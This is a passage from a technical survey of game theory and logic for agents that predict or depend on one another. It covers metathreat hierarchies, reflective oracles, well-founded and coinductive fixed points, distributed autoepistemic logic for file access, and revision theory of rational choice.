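Two players on level 1 are easier to handle, because each needs the other's action and produces one of its own. If both play best responses, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomisation, but if the players can randomise, the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani guarantee that equilibrium probabilities exist. Appel objects that in this standard solution each player chooses as if the other would not notice and respond, although the set-up gives the players access to each other's plans.

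On higher levels, each player could have two strategies, on levels n+1 and n+2. There are then two ways to calculate the pair of actions, depending on whose higher strategy we apply first, and they can give different results. In Chicken, suppose each driver has the level 1 strategy of playing a best response and the level 2 strategy of committing to go straight against a best responder. If we apply A's level 2 strategy first, A goes straight and B swerves. If we apply B's first, B goes straight and A swerves. So this repair still leaves open who goes first, and whoever calculates the result has to decide it instead of the players.

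With three players, the definition can fail even if one player is above the other two. Suppose A is on level 2 and B and C are on level 1, where a level 1 strategy responds to the actions of both other players. A sees both strategies and chooses an action, but B's and C's actions still depend on each other, as they would for two players on the same level. For example, if B and C copy each other whatever A does, the definition doesn't determine their actions.

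The lack of symmetry matters less when only one side is a player. Appel compares the hierarchy with a decision maker in an environment that responds to their whole policy. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that leads to the best results given those responses, which places the agent one level above its environment. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is such an environment, and a person who takes the predictor's rule into account chooses only the closed box. The comparison does not apply to two agents who both follow the theory, because neither is merely part of the other's environment.

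### The metathreat hierarchy

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy 2015) described a hierarchy for players on the same level several years before Appel's post. It starts from programs that compare their own text with the opponent's. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate with probability 1/2 if the opponent's text is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Each gets 2 on average, and this is an equilibrium for the same reason as with Howard's program. Both players would do better if they both submitted a similar program that always cooperates with its copy, but neither gains by switching to it alone.

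Kosoy interprets this program as an infinite tower of threats. The program threatens to defect unless the opponent cooperates exactly half the time, to defect unless the opponent makes the same threat, to defect unless the opponent makes the threat about that threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, the players would have no reason to make the highest threat, then no reason to make the one below it, and so on down to the lowest. The metathreat hierarchy gives the tower a top by allowing only finitely many levels.

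In this hierarchy, a level k+1 strategy takes the opponent's level k strategy, tosses some coins, and returns a level k strategy for its own player. Both players can therefore be on the same level. To play two level 1 strategies against each other, we start with any pair of actions and repeatedly replace each player's action with its strategy's response to the other's current action. The outcome of the game is the long-run frequency of each action. On higher levels, the same procedure produces a pair of strategies one level down, and we repeat it until only actions are left.

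The long-run frequencies must not depend on where the players start, so Kosoy requires every strategy to have at least one response that it gives with positive probability whatever the opponent does. Exact copying fails this requirement because it never gives the same response to both actions. But a player can copy with a little forgiveness, by always cooperating after cooperation and cooperating with probability ε after defection. With ten coin tosses, for example, ε can be 1/1024.

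Two such players always cooperate, because their probabilities of cooperating satisfy the same equations as those of Oesterheld's grounded programs. If a forgiving copier meets a player that does roughly the opposite of what it sees, they play all four pairs of actions about equally often, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.

Kosoy believes that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome on level 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but does not prove it. The claim needs a stricter notion than Nash equilibrium, because two players who always defect are also in Nash equilibrium there. In Kosoy's notion, each player chooses every strategy with some probability, and better strategies are exponentially more likely. Kosoy then gradually removes this randomness.

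An example shows why this counts against constant defection. A reluctant copier always defects after defection, and defects with only a tiny probability after cooperation. Against a player who always defects, it gets 1, as another defector would. Against a forgiving copier, it gets about 2, while a defector gets about 1. So the reluctant copier does better than the defector as long as there is some chance of meeting a forgiving copier.

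The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. In a reply about the post, Kosoy notes that forgiving copiers are not an equilibrium if mutual cooperation pays less than the average of the payoffs from exploiting and being exploited. Suppose a player got 7 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, making this average 3.5. Two players who both cooperated with probability 5/6 would then each expect about 3.08, which is more than the 3 they would get if both always cooperated, so both would want to cooperate a little less.

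A short argument in Kosoy's post shows that every game has at least one such equilibrium on every level. Open questions include whether the equilibria stop changing at high enough levels and whether they are always Pareto-optimal. Appel likes the hierarchy because it handles equals by default and extends easily to more than two players, but adds that little is known about it. On higher levels, the players' actions can be correlated, as if they had watched the same coin toss, because both actions depend on the same randomly drawn pair of strategies.

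### Agents that respond to beliefs

Nisan changes the input. An agent of order n+1 does not look at a particular strategy of order n but at a belief, which assigns probabilities to everything the opponent might do at that order. If ΔX stands for the probability distributions on X, and both players have the same actions, then

Aₙ₊₁ = ΔAₙ → ΔAₙ

Two agents of the same order play as follows:

1. Find a pair of beliefs that are consistent, meaning that each agent's response to its belief about the other is exactly what the other believes about it.
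2. Draw an agent of the next lower order for each player from these beliefs.
3. Repeat until only actions are left.

A first-order agent that plays a best response reaches a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself. A second-order agent sees how the opponent responds and picks the action that leads to the best result. Nisan's requirement of consistent beliefs prevents the crash we might otherwise expect when two second-order agents play Chicken. Each agent has settled on an action and no longer responds to the other, and each correctly believes the other has done the same. Choosing the best action against an opponent that will not respond is playing a best response, so these agents also reach a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both defect.

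Nisan hopes for a better second-order agent, one that would play a best response to any first-order agent and reach a Pareto-optimal outcome against itself, but leaves its construction for later.

There may also be several consistent pairs of beliefs. Nisan calculates each player's payoff using the pair that is worst for that player, which gives a lower bound on what the player can expect. For two best responders in Chicken, the bound is 1, because in one of the equilibria the player swerves while the other goes straight. The bound is also 1 for two players who copy each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where any shared probability of cooperation is consistent and the worst case is that both defect.

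Indifference causes a further difficulty. In matching pennies, the only consistent beliefs give heads and tails equal probability, which leaves both players indifferent. If one of them always plays heads when indifferent, no pair of beliefs is consistent. Nisan replies that a realistic agent never knows its belief exactly. It would keep asking for more decimal places without ever learning whether the probability was exactly 0.5, and tiny errors would make its choice random.

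### An infinite level

In all these hierarchies, an agent can think only about agents below it or about their choices at lower levels. Nisan would like a top level, A∞, whose members could take one another as input:

A∞ = ΔA∞ → ΔA∞

This is impossible with ordinary sets and functions, again because there are more functions than things for them to apply to. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics that gives meaning to programs that operate on programs, avoids the problem by allowing only continuous functions. Roughly, any finite part of such a function's output may depend on only a finite part of its input. Nisan expects the standard methods of domain theory to produce infinite-order agents, but says this depends on details that remain to be worked out, such as how to combine probabilities with these methods and whether a strategic agent can calculate consistent beliefs in a continuous way.

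If the construction worked, an agent that looked at infinite-order agents and then chose an action would itself be an infinite-order agent, so adding another level would produce no new kind of agent. Dropping the continuity requirement would allow orders beyond infinity, but then two agents of the same order might have no equilibrium.

It is still undecided what should happen when two players copy each other. A commenter on Appel's post proposes an infinite level in which a copier that meets another copier never reaches an answer, and considers this acceptable. This amounts to taking the least fixed point, where the players' actions stay undefined because nothing forces a choice. A commenter on Nisan's post suggests picking the most random of the consistent distributions instead, which would make all four pairs of actions equally likely and give each player an average payoff of 2.

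### Reflective oracles

Equals who simply want the highest payoff can predict each other rigorously by using an oracle, an imaginary device from the theory of computation that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. The best-known kind determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish. But a program that consults this oracle is no longer ordinary, and the oracle cannot in general predict it. So there are levels here too, and each oracle answers questions only about the machines below it.

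Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine, M, that finishes with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle's answers follow three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
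- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all such questions at once. Random answers make this possible. Suppose Contrary, which does the opposite of any prediction about it, outputs 1 to cooperate and 0 to defect, and asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 0 and 1 equally often, Contrary cooperates exactly half the time, and the third rule allows that. The oracle can correctly report this probability to anyone who asks, but not which action Contrary will take on a given occasion.

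A player with two actions can use the oracle to find a best response. First scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(1) and u(0) be the payoffs from actions 1 and 0 in a given run of the game. The player describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether that machine outputs 1 more than half the time. It does so exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the player can just take the oracle's answer as its action. To work out the payoffs, the machine has to run the opponent's program, but that program also only asks the oracle a single question and then stops. There is no nest of simulations inside it.

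In Chicken, let action 1 be going straight, and suppose the opponent goes straight with probability s. Going straight then pays 3(1 − s) and swerving pays 2 − s. After scaling, the machine outputs 1 with probability (2 − s)/3. If s is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2 and the player goes straight. If s is above 1/2, the probability is below 1/2 and the player swerves. If s is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random.

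The main theorem about games is that the probabilities with which such players choose their actions form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. Every reflective oracle therefore leads these players to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has an oracle that leads to it. The randomness comes from the oracle, whereas players in classical game theory choose to randomise. Each player treats its opponent as part of the world it asks about.

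Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the other direction, building games whose equilibria provide an oracle for a limited set of questions. The game for Contrary's question needs three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. The other two play a variant of matching pennies that forces one of them, the copier, to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copier chooses 0, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the main player must be indifferent between the two choices, so it chooses 1 half the time.

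The oracle gives players on the same level a definite outcome, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. In Chicken, one oracle makes A go straight and B swerve, another does the reverse, and a third makes each go straight half the time, with an expected payoff of 1.5 each. Players who use the same oracle avoid the certain crash that two level 2 drivers might face, but only because the choice of oracle has already determined their strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every oracle leads best responders to defect.

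Mutual copying has the same problem. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other cooperates with probability greater than 1/2, and cooperates if the answer is 1. Depending on the oracle, both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate half the time. If one player instead does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the only possible outcome is that both cooperate half the time. The oracle thus gives this second pair a fixed point, which it lacked before, but still leaves the copying pair with several.

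One proposal was to use a cooperative oracle, a reflective oracle that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from the consistent ones. With such an oracle, two copiers in the Prisoner's Dilemma would both cooperate. Appel became pessimistic about the idea after thinking about higher levels. Mathematically, an agent is a strategy paired with a set of payoffs, but the strategy need not be related to the payoffs. An oracle that used those payoffs might therefore select outcomes that further goals no player was pursuing.

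### Learning to predict equals

The players Fallenstein and colleagues describe know the game and can ask about each other's programs. But in an ongoing game between strangers, each player has to learn the other's strategy from its behaviour. A Bayesian player starts with probabilities for many possible strategies and revises them as it observes the other's moves. It can learn to predict its opponent if it gave the opponent's true strategy a positive probability at the start, a condition economists call a grain of truth.

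The problem is to find a rich set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe their opponents use strategies from that set. If a player thinks its opponent might be using any computable strategy, its own best strategy is generally not computable, and so lies outside the set, a level above the strategies the player is reasoning about. Kalai and Lehrer posed this problem in 1993, and several impossibility results followed, including one by Foster and Young.

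*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the grain of truth problem with reflective oracles. It uses the set of strategies that a machine with access to such an oracle can compute. This set includes every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for players with any reasonable beliefs about which strategy in the set they face. A player can therefore reason about opponents who reason about it in the same way.

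Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such Bayesian players repeat a known game indefinitely, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The players don't need to know the game if they use Thompson sampling. Such a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. A 2016 version of the work claimed a solution, but Wyeth and colleagues say it did not correctly formulate or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

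They also show that the strategies are limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates of the probabilities that a strategy gives to each action, and these estimates converge to the true values. But the program cannot compute how close its current estimate is, so a player who stopped it after a million steps would have no guarantee that the estimate was accurate.

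## Inductive rules for agents who depend on one another

A hierarchy of levels avoids circularity because no two agents take each other as input. If two agents do depend on each other, we can write their rules as one inductive definition and work out which cases it admits without running either agent. This takes some care when the rules contain "not" or form a loop.

### True, false and undefined

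Suppose three players follow these rules:

- A cooperates.
- B cooperates if A cooperates.
- C cooperates if B does not.

We can read these rules as an inductive definition and apply them step by step. As with the even numbers, before we apply a rule that contains "not", we have to settle whether the statement it negates is true. It would be a mistake to apply C's rule at the start, when its condition seems to hold only because we have not yet shown that anyone cooperates. We first add A and then B to the agents who cooperate, and then find that C's condition fails, so C defects.

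This example has an obvious order. Denecker and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on which suitable order we pick, and that a construction can find it without being given one. The well-founded reading, which computer scientists first used for programs made of rules, also covers cases where no order exists, by allowing a third value, "undefined". Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic*, set out the general theory. For rules like these, the construction works as follows:

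1. Start with every statement undefined.
2. If some rule for a statement has a true condition, make the statement true.
3. Pick any group of undefined statements and suppose that they are all false. If every rule for every statement in the group then has a false condition, make them all false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything. Whatever is left stays undefined.

Step 3 makes the statements in a loop false. If we suppose that statements which support only each other are all false, none of them has any support left, so they pass the test together. No step makes a group of statements true because they would support each other, so every true statement has a chain of reasons that does not lead back to itself. The order of the steps does not affect the final result.

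### Copiers and opposites

In mutual copying, step 2 changes nothing, because neither player's condition is true yet. If we suppose in step 3 that neither player cooperates, both conditions are false, so the construction makes both statements false and each player gets 1.

Now suppose that B does the opposite of what it finds A doing:

- A cooperates if B cooperates.
- B cooperates if A does not.

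If we suppose that neither cooperates, B's condition becomes true, so the test in step 3 fails. If we suppose only that A doesn't cooperate, the test fails because A's condition is still undefined, as B's cooperation is. The test also fails if we suppose only that B doesn't cooperate, because B's condition depends on A. There are no other groups to try, so both statements stay undefined. Since "undefined" is not an action, anyone who uses the result in a game has to add a default, as Rubinstein did for machines that never finish.

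If two players each do the opposite of the other, their actions are also undefined, even though their rules have two consistent outcomes, each with exactly one player cooperating. Two best responders in Chicken have the same structure because each goes straight if the other swerves. The well-founded reading does not determine which one swerves.

### Accepting every consistent outcome

Van der Hoek and colleagues instead accept any outcome consistent with the players' rules. In their model, a strategy is a decision tree with a condition on each branch. The condition can refer to anyone's past, present or future moves, including the player's own. An outcome is stable if the condition on every branch taken is true, so it is a fixed point of the rules.

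Because the conditions are about behaviour, two players can cooperate even if they write the same condition in different words. But the number of stable outcomes varies:

| Players | Stable outcomes | Well-founded reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two copiers | Both cooperate, or neither does | Neither cooperates |
| A copier and an opposite | None | Both undefined |
| Two opposites | Only A cooperates, or only B does | Both undefined |

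If each player's rule is to cooperate if it cooperates itself, all four pairs of actions are stable.

Larger groups can have less obvious outcomes. Suppose that five people vote, and each votes yes exactly when everyone else does. The only stable outcomes are that all five vote yes or all five vote no. If three of them instead vote yes when a majority does, and the other two keep the original rule, there is a third stable outcome, in which the first three vote yes and the other two vote no.

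Conditions about the past cause less trouble. When two players use tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move, so the only stable outcome is that they cooperate throughout.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a stable outcome exists, so no known method is fast in every case. They turn a logical formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player whose rule is to act exactly when that same player acts, which leaves the player free to act or not. An extra player behaves like Contrary whenever the formula is false, so a stable outcome exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

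The objection that LaVictoire and colleagues reported, that there may be several fixed points or none, is therefore one that van der Hoek and colleagues' own results bear out. Stable outcomes show what the players could consistently do, but not always what they will do. The well-founded reading always gives a single answer, but that answer may be "undefined". (A further approach, which the next section covers, keeps revising a guess.)

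### Greatest fixed points and endless games

A coinductive definition picks out the greatest fixed point of its rules instead of the least. If we read the rules for mutual copying this way, both players cooperate.

Computer scientists use coinduction to reason about infinite objects, and *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) applies it to games that may never end. Suppose that a history of a game is either empty or a move followed by a history. The smallest set that satisfies this definition contains only the finite histories, and the largest also contains the infinite ones. Some sets in between satisfy it too, such as the finite histories together with those that end in "left" repeated forever.

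In Lescanne's main example, the 0,1 game, Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Whoever stops gets 0 and the other gets 1. If nobody ever stops, neither gets a payoff.

To decide which plans are rational, Lescanne uses subgame perfect equilibrium, the same strict requirement that Rasmusen considers for repeated games. The rules are roughly these:

- A plan for a game that is already over qualifies.
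- Any other plan qualifies if the plans for both possible continuations qualify, and the player whose turn it is picks the one that gives it at least as high a payoff as the other.

In a finite game, we can work backwards from the endings, but the 0,1 game has no last turn. Suppose Alice always continues and Bob always stops. Whether this plan qualifies depends on whether the plan for the game two turns later qualifies, and that is the same plan. The dependence is circular, as it is with two copiers. An inductive definition would reject this plan, along with every other plan for the full game.

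A coinductive definition accepts the plan in which Alice always continues and Bob always stops, because no choice in it breaks the rules. Alice gets 1 from continuing and would get 0 from stopping. Bob gets 0 whether he stops now or on his next turn. The definition also accepts the plan in which Alice always stops and Bob always continues, for the same reason.

Lescanne also requires that play reach an end from every point in the game, and defines reaching an end inductively. Without this condition, his coinductive rules for payoffs would allow any payoff for the plan in which both players always continue, since play never reaches an ending that would determine the payoff.

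Suppose Alice continues because she expects Bob to stop, and Bob continues because he expects Alice to stop. Each move is the first move of some equilibrium. If both players keep reasoning this way, the game never ends. Lescanne concludes that such escalation can be rational, although the endless play is not an equilibrium.

The standard example of escalation is the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971. Two people take turns raising their bids by $1. Both pay what they bid, but only the winner gets the object. Suppose the object is worth $10 and Alice has already bid $50. She loses $50 if she stops, but only $41 if she bids once more and Bob then stops.

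Economists often analysed this auction by assuming that the bidders have limited money. The game is then finite, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both to give up at once. Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, find two equilibria in the unlimited auction. In each, one bidder always continues and the other always stops. Both bidders stopping at every turn is not an equilibrium, because Alice could gain $9 by bidding $1 and winning the object. Lescanne and Perrinel at first believed it was, and changed their minds only after failing to prove it with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs.

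The 0,1 game also shows why cutting an infinite game short can mislead. If we cut it after one of Alice's turns, working backwards implies that Alice always continues, while Bob can do anything. If we cut it after one of Bob's turns, their roles are reversed. The only plan that fits both results is for both to continue forever, which is not an equilibrium.

Still, this is a weak sense of "rational". Alice and Bob have conflicting expectations from the start, and in every equilibrium someone stops at some turn. If play goes on forever, any expectation that someone will stop at a particular turn eventually turns out to be wrong, and the player has to adopt another. A player who learned from the other's past moves might well become sceptical.

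Lescanne and Perrinel argue that endless bidding has no payoff, because a player modelled as a computing machine could never finish calculating one. Their two equilibria would hold even if endless bidding counted as a huge loss, because neither bidder could gain by switching to a plan that led to it.

### Agents that refer to each other's statements

Accepting a loop can be dangerous in file access control. Distributed autoepistemic logic was designed with this problem in mind. It extends Moore's 1985 autoepistemic logic, in which an agent's theory is a complete account of what the agent knows. If a statement does not follow from the theory, the agent can conclude that it does not know the statement.

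In the distributed version, each agent has its own theory, which can refer to the others with phrases such as "B says p", meaning that B's statements, together with what they refer to, imply p. *A Query-Driven Decision Procedure for Distributed Autoepistemic Logic with Inductive Definitions* (Ambrossio and Cramer, 2019) uses a form of the logic in which a theory can also contain inductive definitions, for example of who has access to a file. Cramer and colleagues later left these definitions out because they complicated the logic and the applications did not need them. Both forms use the well-founded reading for what the agents say about each other.

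The logic represents each agent by a set of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of the facts that are compatible with its theory. An agent says p if p is true in all of its worlds. Since the theories refer to each other, the logic works out these sets together:

1. For each agent, it keeps a lower bound on what the agent says and an upper bound on what it might say. At first, the lower bound contains only what is true in every world, and the upper bound contains everything.
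2. It uses the bounds to evaluate phrases such as "B says p" as true, false or undefined.
3. It works out which worlds fit each theory, and tightens the bounds. As before, statements that support only each other come out false.
4. It repeats this until the bounds stop changing. If they still differ, some phrases remain undefined.

Every agent has full access to what the others say and don't say. Cramer and colleagues admit that this assumption would be unreasonable for private thoughts but consider it reasonable for public statements.

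In one example of mutual copying, a child asks for candy. The father says yes if the mother does, and the mother says yes if the father does. These rules have two fixed points, one where both parents allow it and one where neither says anything about it. The well-founded reading selects the second. But neither parent forbids candy either, since "the father says no" is also false. The child goes without only if candy requires permission. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such middle position, because a player who doesn't cooperate defects.

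### A professor, a student and a postdoc

Suppose that a professor controls a file. She wants her student to have access, but also wants to let a postdoc block it. In the logic, her rule is:

¬(postdoc says ¬access(student)) ⇒ access(student)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". The system grants access if the professor, as the owner, says that the student has it. It decides as follows:

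1. The postdoc has made no statements, so every world is compatible with his theory. In some of those worlds the student has access.
2. The postdoc therefore does not say that the student lacks access, and the condition of the professor's rule is true.
3. The professor's theory then implies that the student has access, so the system grants it.

If the postdoc later states that the student has no access, the condition becomes false. Nothing else supports the student's access, so the system denies it. Most earlier logics of this kind could not handle the example, because in them, adding a statement never removed a conclusion. Many were designed for systems that rely on signed certificates, which can prove that someone made a statement but not that they didn't make one.

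The logic also limits how far a contradiction spreads. If the postdoc contradicts himself, no world fits his theory, so the logic treats him as saying everything, including that the student has no access. The student loses access, but the professor's unrelated permissions stay in place. If the student contradicts herself, nobody else is affected.

Loops arise when people can pass on access and revoke it. Suppose that a person has access if someone with access has granted it, and nobody with access has revoked it. The owner always has access. Cramer and colleagues consider two difficult cases:

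- The owner grants access to Ben. Cara, an outsider, grants access to herself and revokes Ben's. Her only support is her own grant, so she has no access and her revocation has no effect. Ben keeps his access. If the construction could not test statements by supposing them false, Ben's and Cara's access would both stay undefined, and Cara could lock Ben out by vouching for herself.
- The owner grants access to Ben and Cara, who then revoke each other's. Both also grant access to Dev. Ben and Cara are now like two opposites, so their access is undefined. Dev's is undefined too, although he would have access whichever of them kept it.

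In the second case, the system refuses all three until the owner settles the dispute. Cramer and colleagues defend refusing Dev on the principle that a system should know where a person's authority comes from when it grants them access.

### Asking only what is needed

One way to reach these verdicts is to collect everybody's theory in one place, but people may not want to reveal their whole policy. Ambrossio and Cramer give a procedure in which agents ask each other questions only when the answers could matter:

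1. An agent that receives a question looks for the smallest sets of facts about what others say that would, with its own theory, make the answer yes.
2. It asks the agents concerned about those statements, and they do the same.
3. If answering a question leads back to the same question for the same agent, the procedure stops there. The repeated question gets the answer "false" if the path between the two contains no "not", and "undefined" if it does.
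4. The answers travel back. A question is true if all the facts in one of its sets hold, and false if every set contains a fact that fails. Otherwise it is undefined.

The procedure ends, although it at first resembles the regress of simulations, because it checks for repeated questions and does not try to answer them again. A player who simply runs an opponent's program makes no such check.

Ambrossio and Cramer's example contains both of the pairs above. B supports r if C says r, and C supports r if B says r. If someone asks B about r, B asks C, and C asks B again. The path contains no "not", so the answer is false. B also supports z if C says z, but C supports z if B does not say z. This time the path contains a "not", so the answer is undefined.

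A third agent, A, supports z if B says r or if B does not say r. A asks B about r, learns that B does not say it, and answers yes. A also has another rule that depends on whether B says z, which is undefined, but this doesn't affect A's answer.

An agent asks only about things that could affect its decision. Suppose B's rule is to support p if s is false and A says p. If B's theory already implies that s is true, B never asks A, and so learns nothing unnecessary about A's policy.

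Ambrossio and Cramer prove that the procedure agrees with the well-founded reading whenever there are finitely many objects to reason about. But it can be very slow, because an agent whose theory includes n different statements by others may have to check 3ⁿ combinations, which is about 3.5 billion when n is 20. They therefore present it as a proof of concept.

### Adding payoffs

This logic models knowledge and public statements. Its agents have no payoffs and don't choose their theories, so it cannot show whether anyone would want to adopt a particular rule. To find out, we can treat the rules as programs in a program game.

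Suppose that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits one of three rules: cooperate, defect, or copy the other player. A player defects unless the rules imply that it cooperates. Under the well-founded reading, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two copiers are not in equilibrium, because either could get 3 instead of 1 by cooperating unconditionally. But the other player could then get 4 by defecting. In every equilibrium of this game, both players end up defecting.

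If we use the greatest fixed point instead, two copiers cooperate and get 3 each. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to unconditional cooperation would still get 3, and one who switched to defection would get 1. The least fixed point, which keeps Cara from vouching for herself, also prevents two copiers from cooperating.

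## Circular definitions of rational choice

The agents in the previous section depend on one another by design. Players who want the highest payoff also depend on one another, because what is rational for each depends on what is rational for the other. Some philosophers treat this as a circular definition of rational choice and handle it with a method they first developed for the concept of truth.

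### The circle

Bruni (2019), in *Addressing circular definitions via systems of proofs*, uses an office job to introduce the problem. A company pays Alice for every "like" she places on its clients' websites, so she should place as many as she can. Then the company gives her a colleague, Bob, and changes both contracts. Each now earns more if they both like or both dislike a site than if they disagree, so each should like a site if the other is going to like it.

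Bruni turns this into a general, circular definition: an action is rational for a player if it is a best response to an action that is rational for the other player.

If we read this as an inductive definition, no action is ever rational. The induction has no base case, because an action can be rational only if some action of the other player is already rational. This holds even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is the best response to everything. A's defection is rational only if some action of B's is rational, and any action of B's is rational only if some action of A's is. The least fixed point is therefore empty, and the well-founded reading gives the same result.

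The greatest fixed point does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it contains only defection for both players. But in Alice and Bob's game it contains both liking and disliking for each of them, which doesn't help them match.

### Revising a hypothesis

Revision theory began in the early 1980s with work on truth by the philosophers Hans Herzberger, Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap. The sentence "this sentence is false", for example, turns out to be false if we suppose it is true, and true if we suppose it is false. Revision theorists study this pattern of changing verdicts instead of banning the sentence. In 1993, Gupta and Belnap extended the method to circular definitions in general, and Gupta and André Chapuis later applied it to rational choice.

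Bruni compares the method to measuring a table. The table is one metre long if it is as long as something else that is one metre long. This definition is circular, but that causes no trouble in practice, because the person measuring supposes that the ruler is one metre long. The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate that supposition is.

For a two-player game, the method works as follows:

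1. Pick any action for each player and suppose that these two actions are rational. This pair is the hypothesis.
2. Find each player's best response to the action that the hypothesis gives the other player.
3. Make these two responses the new hypothesis, and repeat.

If BR_A(b) is A's best response to b, and BR_B(a) is B's best response to a, one revision is

(a, b) → (BR_A(b), BR_B(a))

Suppose for now that there is always exactly one best response. If A has m actions and B has n, there are only mn possible hypotheses, so the sequence must return to an earlier hypothesis within mn revisions and repeat from then on. A hypothesis is stable if revision leaves it unchanged.

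Circular definitions whose revisions are complete after finitely many stages are the subject of Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions*, which treats the whole process of revision as the content of the definition. (With infinitely many possible hypotheses, a sequence may never repeat, and theorists then need a further rule for what to suppose after infinitely many revisions.)

A single sequence shows only what is rational given its starting hypothesis. If an action eventually appears and stays in every sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis, we can call it rational unconditionally. A review of Gupta's 2011 book *Truth, Meaning, Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this step from hypothetical to categorical information as the book's unifying theme.

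### The procedure in several games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every hypothesis becomes mutual defection after one revision and stays there, so defection is rational without qualification.

The Commitment Game, in which simulation could hurt the simulator, can take two revisions to reach a stable outcome. Left is always best for the column player, and the row player should answer Left with Down and Right with Up. If we start from Up and Right, the first revision gives Up and Left, and the second gives Down and Left, which is stable.

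In Alice and Bob's game, the hypotheses "both like" and "both dislike" are stable. If we suppose that Alice likes a site and Bob dislikes it, each switches to match the other, so Alice dislikes it and Bob likes it. The next revision switches them back, and this continues forever. The Battle of the Sexes behaves the same way, because each player's best response is again to match the other. In Chicken, the stable hypotheses are the two in which exactly one driver swerves, while "both swerve" and "both go straight" alternate.

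Matching pennies never settles. Suppose that A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Writing A's choice first, and H and T for heads and tails, we get

(H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, H) → (H, H)

The player who loses under one hypothesis switches choices in the next, which makes the other player lose. The cycle contains all four hypotheses, so the starting point doesn't matter.

Mutual copying fits the same procedure if we replace best responses with the players' rules:

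| Players | Stable hypotheses | Other hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Best responders in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Become mutual defection |
| Alice and Bob | Both like, or both dislike | Alternate |
| Best responders in matching pennies | None | All four form a cycle |
| Two copiers | Both cooperate, or both defect | Alternate |
| A copier and an opposite | None | All four form a cycle |

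Revision, unlike an inductive definition, gives the same result for two copiers whether we write their rules to define who cooperates or who defects. But it doesn't select one of the two stable outcomes.

The nested simulation described earlier carries out these revisions physically. The default actions of the innermost players are the starting hypothesis, and each level above revises it once. This is why a copier and an opposite in the simulation repeat their actions every four levels.

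### Stable hypotheses and equilibria

A hypothesis is stable exactly when each player's action is the best response to the other's, so that the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. Gupta noticed this correspondence, according to Bruni's *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (2018). It covers only equilibria in which neither player randomises, and it requires every action to have a strict best response, meaning one with a higher payoff than any alternative.

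Matching pennies is a counterexample to Bruni's further claim that every two-player game without ties has a stable hypothesis. The claim relies on the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which states that every monotone operator has a fixed point. But that fixed point is a set of actions, and it need not contain exactly one action for each player. In matching pennies, the only fixed points are the empty set and the set that contains heads and tails for both players.

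Revision also gives no reason to prefer one stable hypothesis to another. In one of Bruni's examples, two prisoners each get −5 if both confess and −2 if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets −3 and the other gets −10. Each prisoner's best response is to do whatever the other does, so it is stable for both to confess and also for both to stay silent, even though both prisoners prefer the second outcome. The procedure only compares outcomes that differ in one player's action, so it never compares these two directly.

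### Ties and trembling hands

If a player has two equally good responses, the revised hypothesis is no longer unique. Bruni gives this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

When the row player chooses Top, the column player gets 2 from either Middle or Right, and both (Top, Middle) and (Top, Right) are equilibria. Revision starting from (Top, Left) leads to both (Bottom, Middle) and (Bottom, Right).

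If we keep all the tied possibilities and revise whole sets of hypotheses, a set can be stable even if none of its members is an equilibrium. In Alice and Bob's game, for example, revision turns each mismatch into the other, so the set containing both mismatches never changes.

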